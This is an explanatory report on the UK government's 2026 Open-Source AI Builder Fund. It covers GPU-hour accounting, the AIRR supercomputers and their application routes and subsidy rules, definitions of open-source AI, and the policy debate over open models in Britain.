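# The UK's Open-Source AI Builder Fund: public computing power for open-source AI developers

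## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

The Open-Source AI Builder Fund is an allocation of 160,000 GPU-hours, a measure of processing time on supercomputers, that the British government set aside for developers of open-source artificial intelligence. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, announced it on 10 June 2026 at the AI Summit, a conference in London Tech Week. Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* reported his promise to developers that "we will not leave you stuck at prototype". The time was for the strongest projects from Hack for Impact, a hackathon (a short contest in which teams build working software) that the government and the chipmaker Nvidia had held the weekend before. The UK government's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026), the press release for the speech, gave the aim as making Britain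 "the world's go-to destination for open-source AI builders" and valued the time at over £500,000.

The fund gives teams computing time, which they cannot spend on wages or data. Nine days later, Alford (2026) set out the rest of the offer in *Open Source AI Builder Pack*: mentoring, a small cash stipend and a panel of young developers to advise ministers.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) created the fund. DSIT was the ministry in charge of AI policy until it was abolished in July 2026. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, checks who is eligible and awards time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the public AI supercomputers at Bristol and Cambridge. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a government team that builds AI tools for public services, provides the mentors.

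### What a GPU-hour measures

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip originally designed to draw images on a screen. It has thousands of small cores that do simple arithmetic simultaneously, while an ordinary processor has fewer, more powerful cores. Stanford HAI's *What is a Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)?* explains that this suits AI because the work consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, which splits into many small calculations that can be done at the same time. People in the field call this kind of processing power "compute".

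A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so ten GPUs used for an hour and one GPU used for ten hours both come to ten GPU-hours. The Bristol machine, Isambard-AI, groups its GPUs into "nodes" of four, and Isambard's *Accounting* guide counts a node-hour as four GPU-hours. The whole Builder Fund would therefore come to 40,000 node-hours on that machine. Usage is based on what a job occupies, whether or not its GPUs are busy. A job that takes two of a node's GPUs but all of its ordinary processor cores uses four GPU-hours every hour, because nobody else can use the node while it runs.

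The official valuation works out at a little over £3 per GPU-hour, which is believable. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical paper on an American model, assumed $2 per hour for Nvidia's H100, the type of GPU in Isambard-AI. The package value of "more than £500 million" in The AI Summit London's (2026) write-up of the speech must be wrong, because it would mean more than £3,000 per GPU-hour.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

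A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and a modest amount of code that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. In training, the model makes a prediction about an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, called pre-training, produces a general-purpose base model. For leading systems, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

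In fine-tuning, a developer takes a trained model and trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as hospital scans or planning documents, so that it does one job better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates the compute this needs as moderate and the human labour as high, since people have to collect and check the examples. Fine-tuning is part of "post-training", which covers everything developers do to a base model before releasing it.

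Inference is the use of a trained model to produce an answer when a person asks a question. One answer takes very little compute, but the total rises with the number of users, the number of questions they ask and the length of the answers. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, use more compute per question than models that answer straight away.

Few developers publish the resources each stage used. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) did so in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) gives a total for Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trained on a public supercomputer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) lists everything paid for in a small experiment that fine-tuned models to spot unsafe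 prompts.

| Work | GPU-hours | Type of GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run of the largest Apertus model | over 6 million | Nvidia GH200 |
| Pre-training Olmo 3 (32 billion parameters) | about 1.05 million | Nvidia H100 |
| Post-training the same model to reason in steps | 96,561 | Nvidia H100 |
| Post-training the same model to follow instructions | 7,128 | Nvidia H100 |
| The whole prompt-safety study, all runs included | 109 | Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer card |

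The 109 GPU-hours cost $88.60. They aren't directly comparable with the GPU-hours listed above, because a GPU-hour measures time and a data-centre chip does far more work in an hour than a gaming card. The table is therefore useful for little more than comparing orders of magnitude.

The reasoning version of Olmo 3 needs over thirteen times the GPU-hours of the plain one because its makers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training rewards whatever led to a correct one. The attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) each. Producing them, which is inference, took 87% of the energy in the reinforcement learning stage. A project can therefore use most of its training budget on running the model.

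The Olmo figures in the table also cover only the runs that worked. Morrison and colleagues found that 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3 went to trials, comparisons and failures, and that the share was above 91% in each post-training stage. A team that had to find its own post-training recipe with the same amount of trial and error would need more than ten times the GPU-hours of the final run. Most hackathon teams are in that position, although they can borrow other people's recipes and will usually want something much simpler.

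Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a shortcut for fine-tuning a model that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on beside them. A layer of the model normally computes *Y = XW*, where *X* is its input and *W* is its grid of weights. With LoRA, the layer computes *Y = XW + αXAB*, where *A* and *B* are two thin strips of new numbers and *α* scales their effect. Training changes only the strips. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with strips 16 wide adjusts about 131,000. *LoRAFusion* (2025) reports a nearly eightfold saving in memory.

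### Open source and open weights

In ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning: the author publishes the code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The term fits AI badly because the central part of a model is its weights, which are numbers set by training rather than written by people. Someone can have a complete copy of a model's weights and no way to find out what text it learned from.

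The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for open-source AI. It starts from four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To qualify, a developer must release the parameters, the full code for training and running the system, and "data information". Data information is a description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and a list of where to get any data that is public or for sale. The developer may withhold data that cannot be shared, but must still describe it.

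"Open weights" is a much lower standard, met by any model whose parameters anyone can download and run, even if the developer keeps the rest secret. Some licences also limit what users may do. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Google's Gemma 4 as "restricted use" in the model table published with its study of open models. A developer with only the weights can still run the model, fine-tune it and build a product on it, which is enough for many purposes. But they cannot check whether the training text contained private records or the answers to a test, and they cannot rebuild the model without a flaw they have found. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that the original developer's choices become the defaults for everyone downstream.

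Hardly any well-known model meets the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), from the organisation behind the Firefox browser, reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information in the definition. The review covered prominent releases, so fully open models may still exist among lesser-known ones. The European Open Source AI Index, which ranks models by how much their makers disclose, places Apertus and Olmo near the top. The models ranked there come mostly from universities, public consortia and non-profits.

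The British government's documents appear to use "open source" in the loose sense. The June press release doesn't define the term. The closest it comes to a definition is saying that communities of developers build open source by improving each other's work. Alford likewise offers the compute to teams "building open-source AI tools" without defining the term. An earlier UK government press release, about a fellowship that Meta paid for, called Meta's Llama an open-source model. However, OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), a report from a British body that promotes open technology, describes Llama 2 as "never open source", and the European Open Source AI Index finds very little open about Llama beyond the weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the government's own AI Security Institute, uses the stricter term "open weight" throughout and defines it.

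Under the June wording, a team could build its tool on an open-weight model, publish its own code and apparently qualify for the Builder Fund, even though nobody outside the company that made the model could reconstruct that model. A stricter reading would push applicants towards Apertus, Olmo and a handful of other models.

### Why a free model still needs compute

Open-weight models are good enough to be worth building on. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In September, Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete, and put the best open model three points behind the best closed one on an index of general ability. The lag is longer for cyber skills, at six to seven months according to the October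 entry of Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Open-weight models are free to download, but the first obstacle to running one is memory, because the GPU has to hold the weights while the model works. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes, according to *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which fits on a good gaming card. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Tunguz, 2026). At two bytes each, the weights alone take 5,600 gigabytes, which would fill seventy H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Developers can store the weights less precisely, which usually reduces quality somewhat, but even at a quarter of the size, Kimi K3 would need eighteen H100s.

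Most teams will settle for a smaller, less capable model. By Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores twenty-three below. The loss is smaller than it sounds, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU match frontier models within a year of their release.

Adapting a model takes more memory than running it. During full fine-tuning, the GPU has to hold the weights and, for each weight, the current correction and a record of earlier ones. If LoRA cuts memory use nearly eightfold and still needs the 16 gigabytes for the model itself, then full fine-tuning of even an 8-billion-parameter model needs more than 100 gigabytes, which is more than one H100 has. Running a public service also takes more computing power than running a prototype that answers its makers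 one question at a time, because a tool for hospital patients or library users has to answer many people at once for as long as it stays in service.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, draws a harsher conclusion. Whittaker (2026) argues in *Open Source* that open-source AI still needs "huge amounts of data, labor, and infrastructure", so it does little to reduce the power of the companies that have them. Her argument is hard to dispute for pre-training, which takes millions of GPU-hours. It is much weaker for fine-tuning, where a careful study can cost less than $100. A hackathon team is likely to need fine-tuning and inference rather than pre-training.

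In Mozilla's 2026 survey of 1,411 developers, the cost of infrastructure or compute was the most common complaint about open models, at 27%. Among the 286 developers in Western Europe and Israel, it was 25%, just behind maintenance and difficulty of deployment at 27% each, though that difference is too small to mean much in a sample of that size. People who had given up on open models named cost about as often as those who had stayed, but complained more about the day-to-day work of keeping a model running.

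## Britain's public AI supercomputers and who may use them, 2023 to June 2026

The Builder Fund gives away time on computers that the government decided to build in 2023. In March that year, the independent Future of Compute Review recommended a public computing service for AI research, and the government set aside £100 million in the Spring Budget for what became AIRR. The money was part of a £900 million plan for public computing, according to the UK government's *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation* (2023). In September, ministers chose the University of Bristol to host the main machine, Isambard-AI.

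On 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers tripled AIRR's budget to £300 million. Isambard-AI's share was £225 million, and Cambridge was to get a second machine, Dawn. AIRR's main purpose was then safety research. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* promised priority access to the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the risks of the most advanced models. It named researchers as the other intended users and did not mention startups, although UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* did include "industry".

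Dawn, the first of these supercomputers, began early scientific work on its 1,024 Intel GPUs at the start of 2024 and had 140 users on 65 projects by March 2025, according to slides on the website of ARCHER2 (2025), the national supercomputing service in Edinburgh. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining an ordinary processor with a GPU. It was due in summer 2024, but the University of Bristol's *UK’s most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* dates the launch to 17 July 2025, about a year late.

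Isambard-AI cost £225 million to build, and the government is paying another £75 million to run it for five years, according to TechFinitive's *UK unveils its AI supercomputer*. If every chip ran nonstop for those five years, the machine would supply about 239 million GPU-hours at roughly £1.26 each. The real cost per GPU-hour must be higher because no supercomputer is that busy, but it is probably still well below the rate of about £3 that DSIT used to value the Builder Fund. At £1.26 per GPU-hour, the whole fund would cost the public about £200,000.

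By the time Isambard-AI opened, the government had promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. It made the promise in its main AI strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. The Compute Roadmap of July 2025 set out how the government would spend the £1 billion it had allocated, Government Technology's *Compute roadmap to boost AI* reported.

### Zenith and the end of Dawn

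The first expansion was at Cambridge, where the government announced £36 million in January 2026 to make the site six times more powerful by spring. DSIT paid £16 million and UKRI £20 million, according to *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer* in the student newspaper Varsity. The UK government's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* reported that Dawn had supported over 350 projects by then. Users who signed up to speak at *AIRR@CAM 2026*, a University of Cambridge user day in May, included a company building a model for engineering biology, an Oxford cancer vaccine project and a researcher working on audio and music.

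The new machine, Zenith, formally launched on Wednesday 10 June 2026, the day Narayan announced the Builder Fund, but it was not yet open for general use. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists August as the start of early access, so Zenith added little or nothing to the computing time available to developers in June.

DCD (2026), a data-centre news site, reported that Cambridge had not revealed Zenith's precise specifications at the launch, so it is impossible to work out how many GPU-hours it can supply. The guide describes a single node, which has eight AMD MI355X GPUs with 288 gigabytes of memory each, more than three times as much as an H100. Reduced to a quarter of its normal size, the very large open-weight model Kimi K3 would fit on one node.

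Code that uses PyTorch, a standard library for training models, generally runs unchanged on the AMD chips, according to the guide, even though much AI software is written for Nvidia's. The Cambridge team had been pleasantly surprised to find the same with Dawn's Intel chips. One common PyTorch tool for starting large jobs works only within a single Zenith node of eight GPUs, but most small teams won't need more than that at once.

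New users can no longer apply for Dawn, though they still could in June 2026. The 4 June version of the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* listed Dawn and Isambard-AI as the two AIRR machines. On 15 October, UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith on both of its open application routes. Cambridge University Hospitals' announcement, *Trust welcomes enhanced AI power to benefit healthcare*, explicitly says that Zenith replaces Dawn. The Sovereign AI Fund's website still named Dawn in December, which looks like an oversight.

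### The access routes

AIRR allocates computing time through several "routes", each with its own size limit and rules. None of them provides money, and every project must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The table covers the four general routes.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Who may apply | Permitted work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | first use of an AI supercomputer; testing and benchmarking code | open, no deadline |
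| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | 3 months | UK-registered micro, small and medium-sized businesses | early development of AI products before they go on sale | open, no deadline |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | larger projects on new algorithms, AI-assisted work, data and early products | **closed** 16 January 2026 |
| Open Access | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | researchers and AI developers in universities, companies, the public sector and other organisations | AI for science, including medicine, materials, fusion, quantum technology and engineering biology | **closed** 17 July 2026 |

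No route covers requests between 20,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours. A company that needed more than Rapid Access allowed had to more than double its request and enter a much harder competition. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, the notice for Innovator, offered 2 million GPU-hours, enough for thirteen of that route's largest awards or forty of its smallest. The UK government's *AI open access call* offered 8 million, all on Isambard-AI, enough for only five of its largest awards. The whole Builder Fund provides slightly more computing time than the largest single Innovator award.

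Open Access was also a poor fit for many open-source projects. It permitted "early-stage development of AI products", but listed this under AI for scientific discovery. A team with a tool for planning departments or public libraries would have struggled to show that its work fitted that heading. Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and could not get further without more of them.

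### An application step by step

Rapid Access is the closest fit for a hackathon team that has become a company. The applicant registers on the AIRR Portal website with an email address and picks an open call. According to UKRI's *AIRR Portal* guide, it must provide a title, a summary that UKRI may publish, the project's length in days and a choice of machine. The applicant then uploads two forms. One covers the organisation, its costs and any previous subsidies, and the other contains the answers that officials use to judge the project.

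UKRI's Rapid Access guidance of November 2025 allows applicants to use generative AI to write their applications, but says that any application containing a link to an outside website will be rejected. This is awkward for open-source developers, who have to describe their work without linking to it, even though a public code page is often their best evidence.

UKRI's notice for Rapid Access, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, requires the applicant to be a registered UK business with a company number, and the project lead to have a contract with it that lasts longer than the project. These rules would exclude many hackathon teams, because a team without a company cannot apply. Gateway accepts universities and companies of any size, but the project lead still needs a contract with an eligible organisation, and UKRI does not accept Gmail addresses on the application.

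An official from UKRI or the ministry then gives the application what UKRI calls a "light touch review", checking whether the project is within AIRR's scope, whether access would add value and whether there are any compliance concerns. In the November 2025 guidance, UKRI aimed to review applications monthly and get successful applicants onto a machine within two months. The current notice sets targets of weekly reviews and a wait of at most two weeks.

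The other routes are slower or more competitive. Gateway awards computing time every fortnight, and applicants can expect to wait about a month. Officials sort applications into three tiers. If there isn't enough time for everyone in the top tier, they draw lots among them, giving priority to newcomers. For Innovator and Open Access, UKRI had each applicant review about five proposals from a separate pool, so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. Applicants who missed the review deadline were automatically rejected.

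#### The subsidy rules

Free computing time is a subsidy when it goes to a business, so the Subsidy Control Act 2022 applies. UKRI enforces it by capping the share of a project's total cost that the free time can make up. The company has to pay for the rest. The cap depends on the size of the company and on how close the work is to a finished product:

| Size of company | Feasibility studies and industrial research | Experimental development |
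|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large (not eligible for Rapid Access) | 50% | 25% |

Universities are exempt from the caps, but for companies the caps make a "free" award fairly expensive. If a small company gets the full 20,000 GPU-hours and UKRI values them at the Builder Fund's rate, the award is worth £62,500. A feasibility study would then have to cost at least £89,000 in total, with the company contributing about £27,000. An experimental development project, probably the right category for turning a prototype into a product, would have to cost at least £139,000, with the company contributing about £76,000. UKRI welcomes software development and staff training as project costs, so a company that already pays a developer or two could meet the requirement without much trouble, but a team of unpaid volunteers would find it very hard.

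#### Starting work, and unused hours

Successful applicants get an offer letter with the terms and, where needed, a subsidy notice. They fill in an equality monitoring form, receive a link to the project by email and accept the terms by logging in. They may ask for a start date up to a month after applying, but cannot postpone it once UKRI has made the award.

The three months then run whether or not the team is ready. UKRI considers extensions only in exceptional circumstances, and its rules don't provide for carrying over unused hours, so a team effectively loses them. Using 20,000 GPU-hours in three months takes about nine GPUs running day and night. A team that kept one four-GPU node on Isambard-AI busy for the whole period would use fewer than 9,000, and one that ran jobs only in office hours would use far fewer. Many first-time users will probably leave much of a full award unused.

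A project that has used over 90% of its award and still has time left may ask once for another 50%, which would bring a Rapid Access project to 30,000 GPU-hours. UKRI has to check the subsidy limits again first.

On the larger routes, UKRI tried to avoid waste from the start. It expected Innovator applicants to have already used a smaller award. If they hadn't, it held back part of the new award until they had shown the project worked at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours. Open Access projects have usage quotas over their lifetime. Officials may pause projects on either route for urgent national needs, with as much notice as they can give.

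### Supply and demand in June 2026

Startups that needed more compute could apply to the Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in British AI companies and also gives startups time on AIRR. It officially launched on 16 April 2026 with up to £500 million. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* put the maximum at 1 million GPU-hours per startup, fifty times the Rapid Access limit. The fund was looking for "strategically significant" companies in fields such as health, scientific discovery and more efficient computing. It judged them on their importance to the UK, growth plans, research quality and need for the compute. DSIT had piloted the idea with a call on Isambard-AI that closed in July 2025.

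The first six recipients worked in fields including biology, AI agents, national security and running AI models on British infrastructure. In return, some agreed to give the fund first refusal on a future investment, Computer Weekly reported. The six shared over 3 million GPU-hours, according to Underside's *UK Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), a blog post about the official announcement. If that is right, they received an average of over 500,000 each, about three times the Builder Fund's total GPU-hours.

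Doubleword, one of the startups on Isambard-AI, uses it for inference, which shows that AIRR can run models as well as train them. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that Doubleword does this for 90–95% less than other leading providers. Hazell works for the centre that runs Isambard-AI, and does not say how much of the saving comes from cheap or free computing time.

Startups asked for far more computing time than the fund could give. During London Tech Week in June, Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, together requesting more than 67 million GPU-hours. (The fund launched in April, less than three months earlier, so it must have started taking applications before then.) Isambard-AI would supply fewer than 48 million GPU-hours if it ran without a break for a year. The startups had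 therefore asked for about seventeen months of the entire machine, which they would have had to share with universities, small firms on the other routes and the government's own safety researchers.

Some of this demand was surely inflated, because the time was free, the limit was high and applicants had little reason to ask for less than they could possibly use. But the average request was around 335,000 GPU-hours, a third of the maximum, so most applicants can't have asked for the full amount. Even if applicants needed only half of the total requested, that would have taken up about 70% of Isambard-AI for a year.

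The fund responded by doubling the computing time available to its startups. It did not disclose the starting figure, so the share of demand this met is unknown. In April, DSIT had spoken of giving startups compute worth tens of millions of pounds over the year. The 67 million GPU-hours would be worth about £210 million at the Builder Fund's rate, so even a doubled allocation probably left most applicants with nothing or much less than they wanted. Since no new machine was ready, the extra hours had to come from the supply everyone else was using.

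The government's longer-term answer was the AI Hardware Plan, which it published on 8 June, two days before the Builder Fund. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) adds up "over £1.1 billion" of public and private money:

- £750 million for a new AIRR supercomputer that combines several types of chip
- up to £150 million from the state-owned British Business Bank for a fund that invests in hardware companies
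- £120 million for hardware innovation
- £80 million for skills
- £18 million for research on hardware security

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had promised £400 million for specialised AI chips earlier the same day, and Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026) described the plan as building on that promise. The £400 million is part of the £750 million, and £150 million of it is for an "advance market commitment", in which the government promises to buy new chips before they are proven in the market. The aim is to give young chip companies, including British ones, a first large customer.

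These first chips are for inference, so the new machine could suit open-source developers who need to serve a model to many users. Hazell says it is due to go live in 2030, too late to help anyone who won computing time at the June hackathon.

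## How open source became a goal of UK AI policy, 2025 to May 2026

Open source entered British AI policy as advice on how the government should build its own software. Ministers had asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, for a national strategy, which became the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Three of its fifty recommendations mention open source. Clifford wanted officials to support open-source tools that other organisations could adopt, to publish the code of government AI systems where possible, and to share such tools on a website called the AI Knowledge Hub. All three are in the chapter on adopting AI, which is mostly about public services. Open source doesn't come up in the chapter on homegrown AI, where Clifford argued that Britain needed "national champions" and should be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker".

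The government accepted all three the same day, though in more cautious terms. Clifford had written of "mandating" open sourcing, but the government's response committed it to open-source code "whenever appropriate". It also promised some "quick wins", including publishing the code of one or two tools then on trial and running hackathons to involve startups. The Builder Fund's teams came from a hackathon seventeen months later.

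The government published the code of one such tool, Caddy, in July 2025. Caddy, which i.AI developed with the charity Citizens Advice, finds relevant guidance for call-centre advisers during calls. In early tests on 1,000 calls, it could halve response times, and 80% of its answers needed no changes. A closed model might have done as well, but publishing the code lets any other call centre use it for free.

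In January 2026, the government announced that it had met 38 of the 50 actions in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) doesn't mention open source. It covers scholarships, headhunting and visas for AI specialists, but leaves out an open-source fellowship, even though ministers named its first members in January too.

### Meta's $1 million fellowship

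On 11 July 2025, in *UK's best AI engineers can apply now to build tech*, the government announced that Meta, the owner of Facebook, would fund the fellowship by giving $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science. The money would pay for AI specialists to spend twelve months in i.AI from January 2026, building open-source tools for public services and national security. Dunton (2026), in *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*, put the gift at about £726,000, which is more than DSIT later said the whole Builder Fund was worth.

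The Alan Turing Institute's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) required applicants to have a British employer that would lend them to the government for a year, and a contract that outlasted the fellowship. It offered to refund salaries of up to £85,000. These terms suited academics and shut out self-employed developers. The UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, published on 27 January 2026, named the five fellows: four university researchers and a data scientist from the Turing Institute. Five salaries at the maximum would come to £425,000, leaving about £300,000 of the funding for everything else.

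Some fellows were to build models that analyse images and video to help councils decide which roads and structures to repair first. Others were to work on AI for defence and national security that runs offline or inside a secure network. One of the five, Shan Luo, normally develops robots with a sense of touch, according to King's College London's *King's robotics and AI specialist helps government upgrade public services* (2026). By June the government was describing the fellows' tools as ranging "from education to policing".

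Open-weight models suit the offline work because a department can run them on its own machines without sending anything to a supplier. The offline work fits less well with the July announcement's promise to open-source everything the fellows made, since a translation tool for the intelligence services might not be suitable to publish. By May 2026, the fellows were less than halfway through their year, so it was too early to judge the scheme by its results.

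The fellowship announcement gave "Llama 3.5" as an example of a model the fellows would use, but Meta never released a model of that name. City AM's *Meta-backed fellowship puts open source in the firing line* named Llama 4 instead. The error is minor, but it suggests that the choice of model received little technical scrutiny.

The government hadn't chosen open models over closed ones. When it named the five fellows, it also announced that Anthropic, an American company whose models are closed, would help build an AI assistant for job seekers, which could become a national service.

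### The February 2026 declaration

Narayan made open source a national aim in a speech to startup founders at the London AI Hub on 10 February 2026. He said that "Britain will be the home of global open source AI talent", according to the official transcript, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (2026). He presented this as part of a British tradition of technology that gives ordinary people more control, citing the World Wide Web and the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer for learners.

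Narayan said he was reaffirming something the government had "felt deeply", which is hard to reconcile with the progress report of a few weeks before. He supported the claim with two existing programmes, the Meta fellowship and a set of free testing tools from the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. He announced no money for open-source developers and set no measure of whether Britain had become their home. The passage was a few sentences in a long speech, and City AM's *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent* led with his promise to refund visa fees.

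Other organisations soon quoted the declaration in different words. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) gives the wording as "the UK will become the home of open source AI", without the word "talent". He may well have said it more than once, since OpenUK also made a film with him and showed it at the British High Commission's party during the AI summit in Delhi that month.

A country can be home to talented people whose work belongs to companies elsewhere. Lwin (2026), in *UK's Going for Gold on AI*, an article for OpenUK, cites the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to other software, as an example of British strength in open source. Some of the people who built it work in London, but they work for Anthropic, a US company. To be home to open-source AI itself, the UK would also need to have the projects and the companies, which takes much more than visas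 and a fellowship.

### Two proposals and their sponsors

The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, argued that Narayan had the right ambition and needed an organisation to carry it out. *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT*, published on 5 March 2026, proposed turning i.AI into a national Open-Source AI Lab. The lab would adapt open models for fields such as health and science, build tools that government departments could share, prepare datasets, and help maintain the open-source software that other systems depend on. A small technical team would run the lab, which would offer fellowships to outside developers and report to the AI minister or the chief AI officer in Downing Street.

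The institute rejected the more popular idea of a British rival to ChatGPT. A month earlier, in *How Middle Powers Can Build Influence in the Age of AI* (2026), it had argued that a state-built model would fall behind the leading ones within months and still run on foreign chips. It thought the skill of adapting models was worth more than any single model. This argument is sensible and suits a country with Britain's budget. But the March proposal includes no budget, so readers can't compare the lab with other uses of the money.

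It names no sponsor either. The institute's largest known donor is the foundation of Larry Ellison, who co-founded Oracle, a company that rents out computing power for AI. Oracle would benefit from wider use of AI whether the models were open or closed, so the connection is a reason to be cautious about the institute's enthusiasm for AI in general more than about its preference for open source.

Public First, a consultancy, had a sponsor with a more direct interest. Meta commissioned Public First's *Capability, control and growth* (2026), and Meta's policy director for northern Europe wrote the foreword. Public First estimated that faster adoption of open-source AI could add £40 billion to the British economy by 2035. If that is a total for the decade, it is a little over 0.1% of what the economy will produce in that time. The consultancy made seven proposals, six of which came with some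 estimate of the benefit:

| Proposal | Cost | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Investment credit for companies that create open-source AI | £69 million a year | over £20 for every £1 |
| Fund to help small firms adopt open-source AI | £100 million | over £1.1 billion |
| British datasets for training AI | low; uses money already set aside for the National Data Library | £1.5 billion by 2035 |
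| Clearer data protection rules for open-source AI | low | £250 million a year by 2035 |
| Preferential access to compute for open-source developers | low; uses AIRR and other existing machines | over £50 million |
| National Open-Source AI Institute | similar to the National Quantum Technologies Programme | up to £50 million |

The quantum programme cost about £1 billion over its first decade. At that scale, the institute would return a small fraction of its cost unless the "wider benefits" that Public First expects were enormous.

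Preferential access to compute is the proposal closest to the Builder Fund. Its cost is "low" only in the sense that the government has already paid for the machines. Startups were already asking for far more time than they could get, so reserving hours for open-source developers would leave fewer for other applicants. Clifford had also warned in the action plan that spreading compute thinly "will have little impact". He wanted large awards for a few projects of national importance, which is nearly the opposite of small awards to hackathon teams. However, a fine-tuning project may not be able to use more than a small award.

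Public First also polled 541 senior people in British businesses in late 2025. Over three-quarters said they would adopt an open-source AI tool made for their industry if one existed. People readily say yes to a hypothetical product with no price or faults, so the result probably doesn't predict sales well. But it is consistent with the idea that businesses lack finished tools more than models. A scheme that helped teams turn prototypes into working products would address that gap, if the help lasted long enough.

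### Whether open models make Britain less dependent

Ministers, Meta and the think tanks all argue for open models on the grounds of control. Kaplan (2025), Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *Meta Backs $1 Million Initiative to Get UK's Best AI Talent* that open models let the government build tools "without being dependent on closed systems from overseas companies". Meta's Llama also comes from an overseas company, but the maker of an open-weight model has much less power over its users. The supplier of a closed model can raise the price, withdraw the model or change its behaviour, and customers' data usually passes through its servers. A department that has downloaded a model's weights avoids these risks. It can keep sensitive files on its own network, and its copy of the model will work the same way in ten years.

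The department still needs chips, nearly all of which foreign companies design, and it will eventually want a better model. Developers who release their weights can stop whenever they like. In February 2026, Lwin reported rumours that Meta was turning to closed models, seven months after the government announced a fellowship that used Llama as its example.

The Tony Blair Institute describes two ways an open model can tie a country to the model's maker. In "vertical lock-in", the model comes with a particular company's chips or cloud service, as when Huawei offered the Chinese model DeepSeek through its cloud in South Africa. In "horizontal lock-in", a country's companies build so many products around one family of models that switching becomes too expensive. Both are risks for Britain, because the most popular open models are Chinese. By the institute's figures, Chinese models recently made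 up 50% to 60% of new open-model adoption and American ones 25% to 30%.

Users of foreign open-weight models therefore don't rely on the maker to keep a service running, but they still rely on foreign suppliers for hardware and future models. This is a good trade-off for many public services. A tool that extracts dates and addresses from planning documents, for example, doesn't need the newest model and could run on the same one for years. A startup whose rivals build on the best closed models is in a weaker position, because it could lose customers within months if it uses an old model.

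Control also depends on knowing what a model does, and openness helps less with this than supporters sometimes imply. An engineer can read ordinary source code line by line, but the Tony Blair Institute concedes that AI models remain "black boxes" even when they are open. A department that has the weights can still test a model as often as it likes, on its own secret data, and be sure that it is using the model it tested.

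### Whether they cost less

The government said in July 2025 that open models "could reduce costs to the taxpayer" and help achieve up to £45 billion in productivity gains. Kaplan also used this figure, which is the government's estimate for digitising public services in general. Neither Kaplan nor the government, in its July announcement, said how much of it depends on the models being open.

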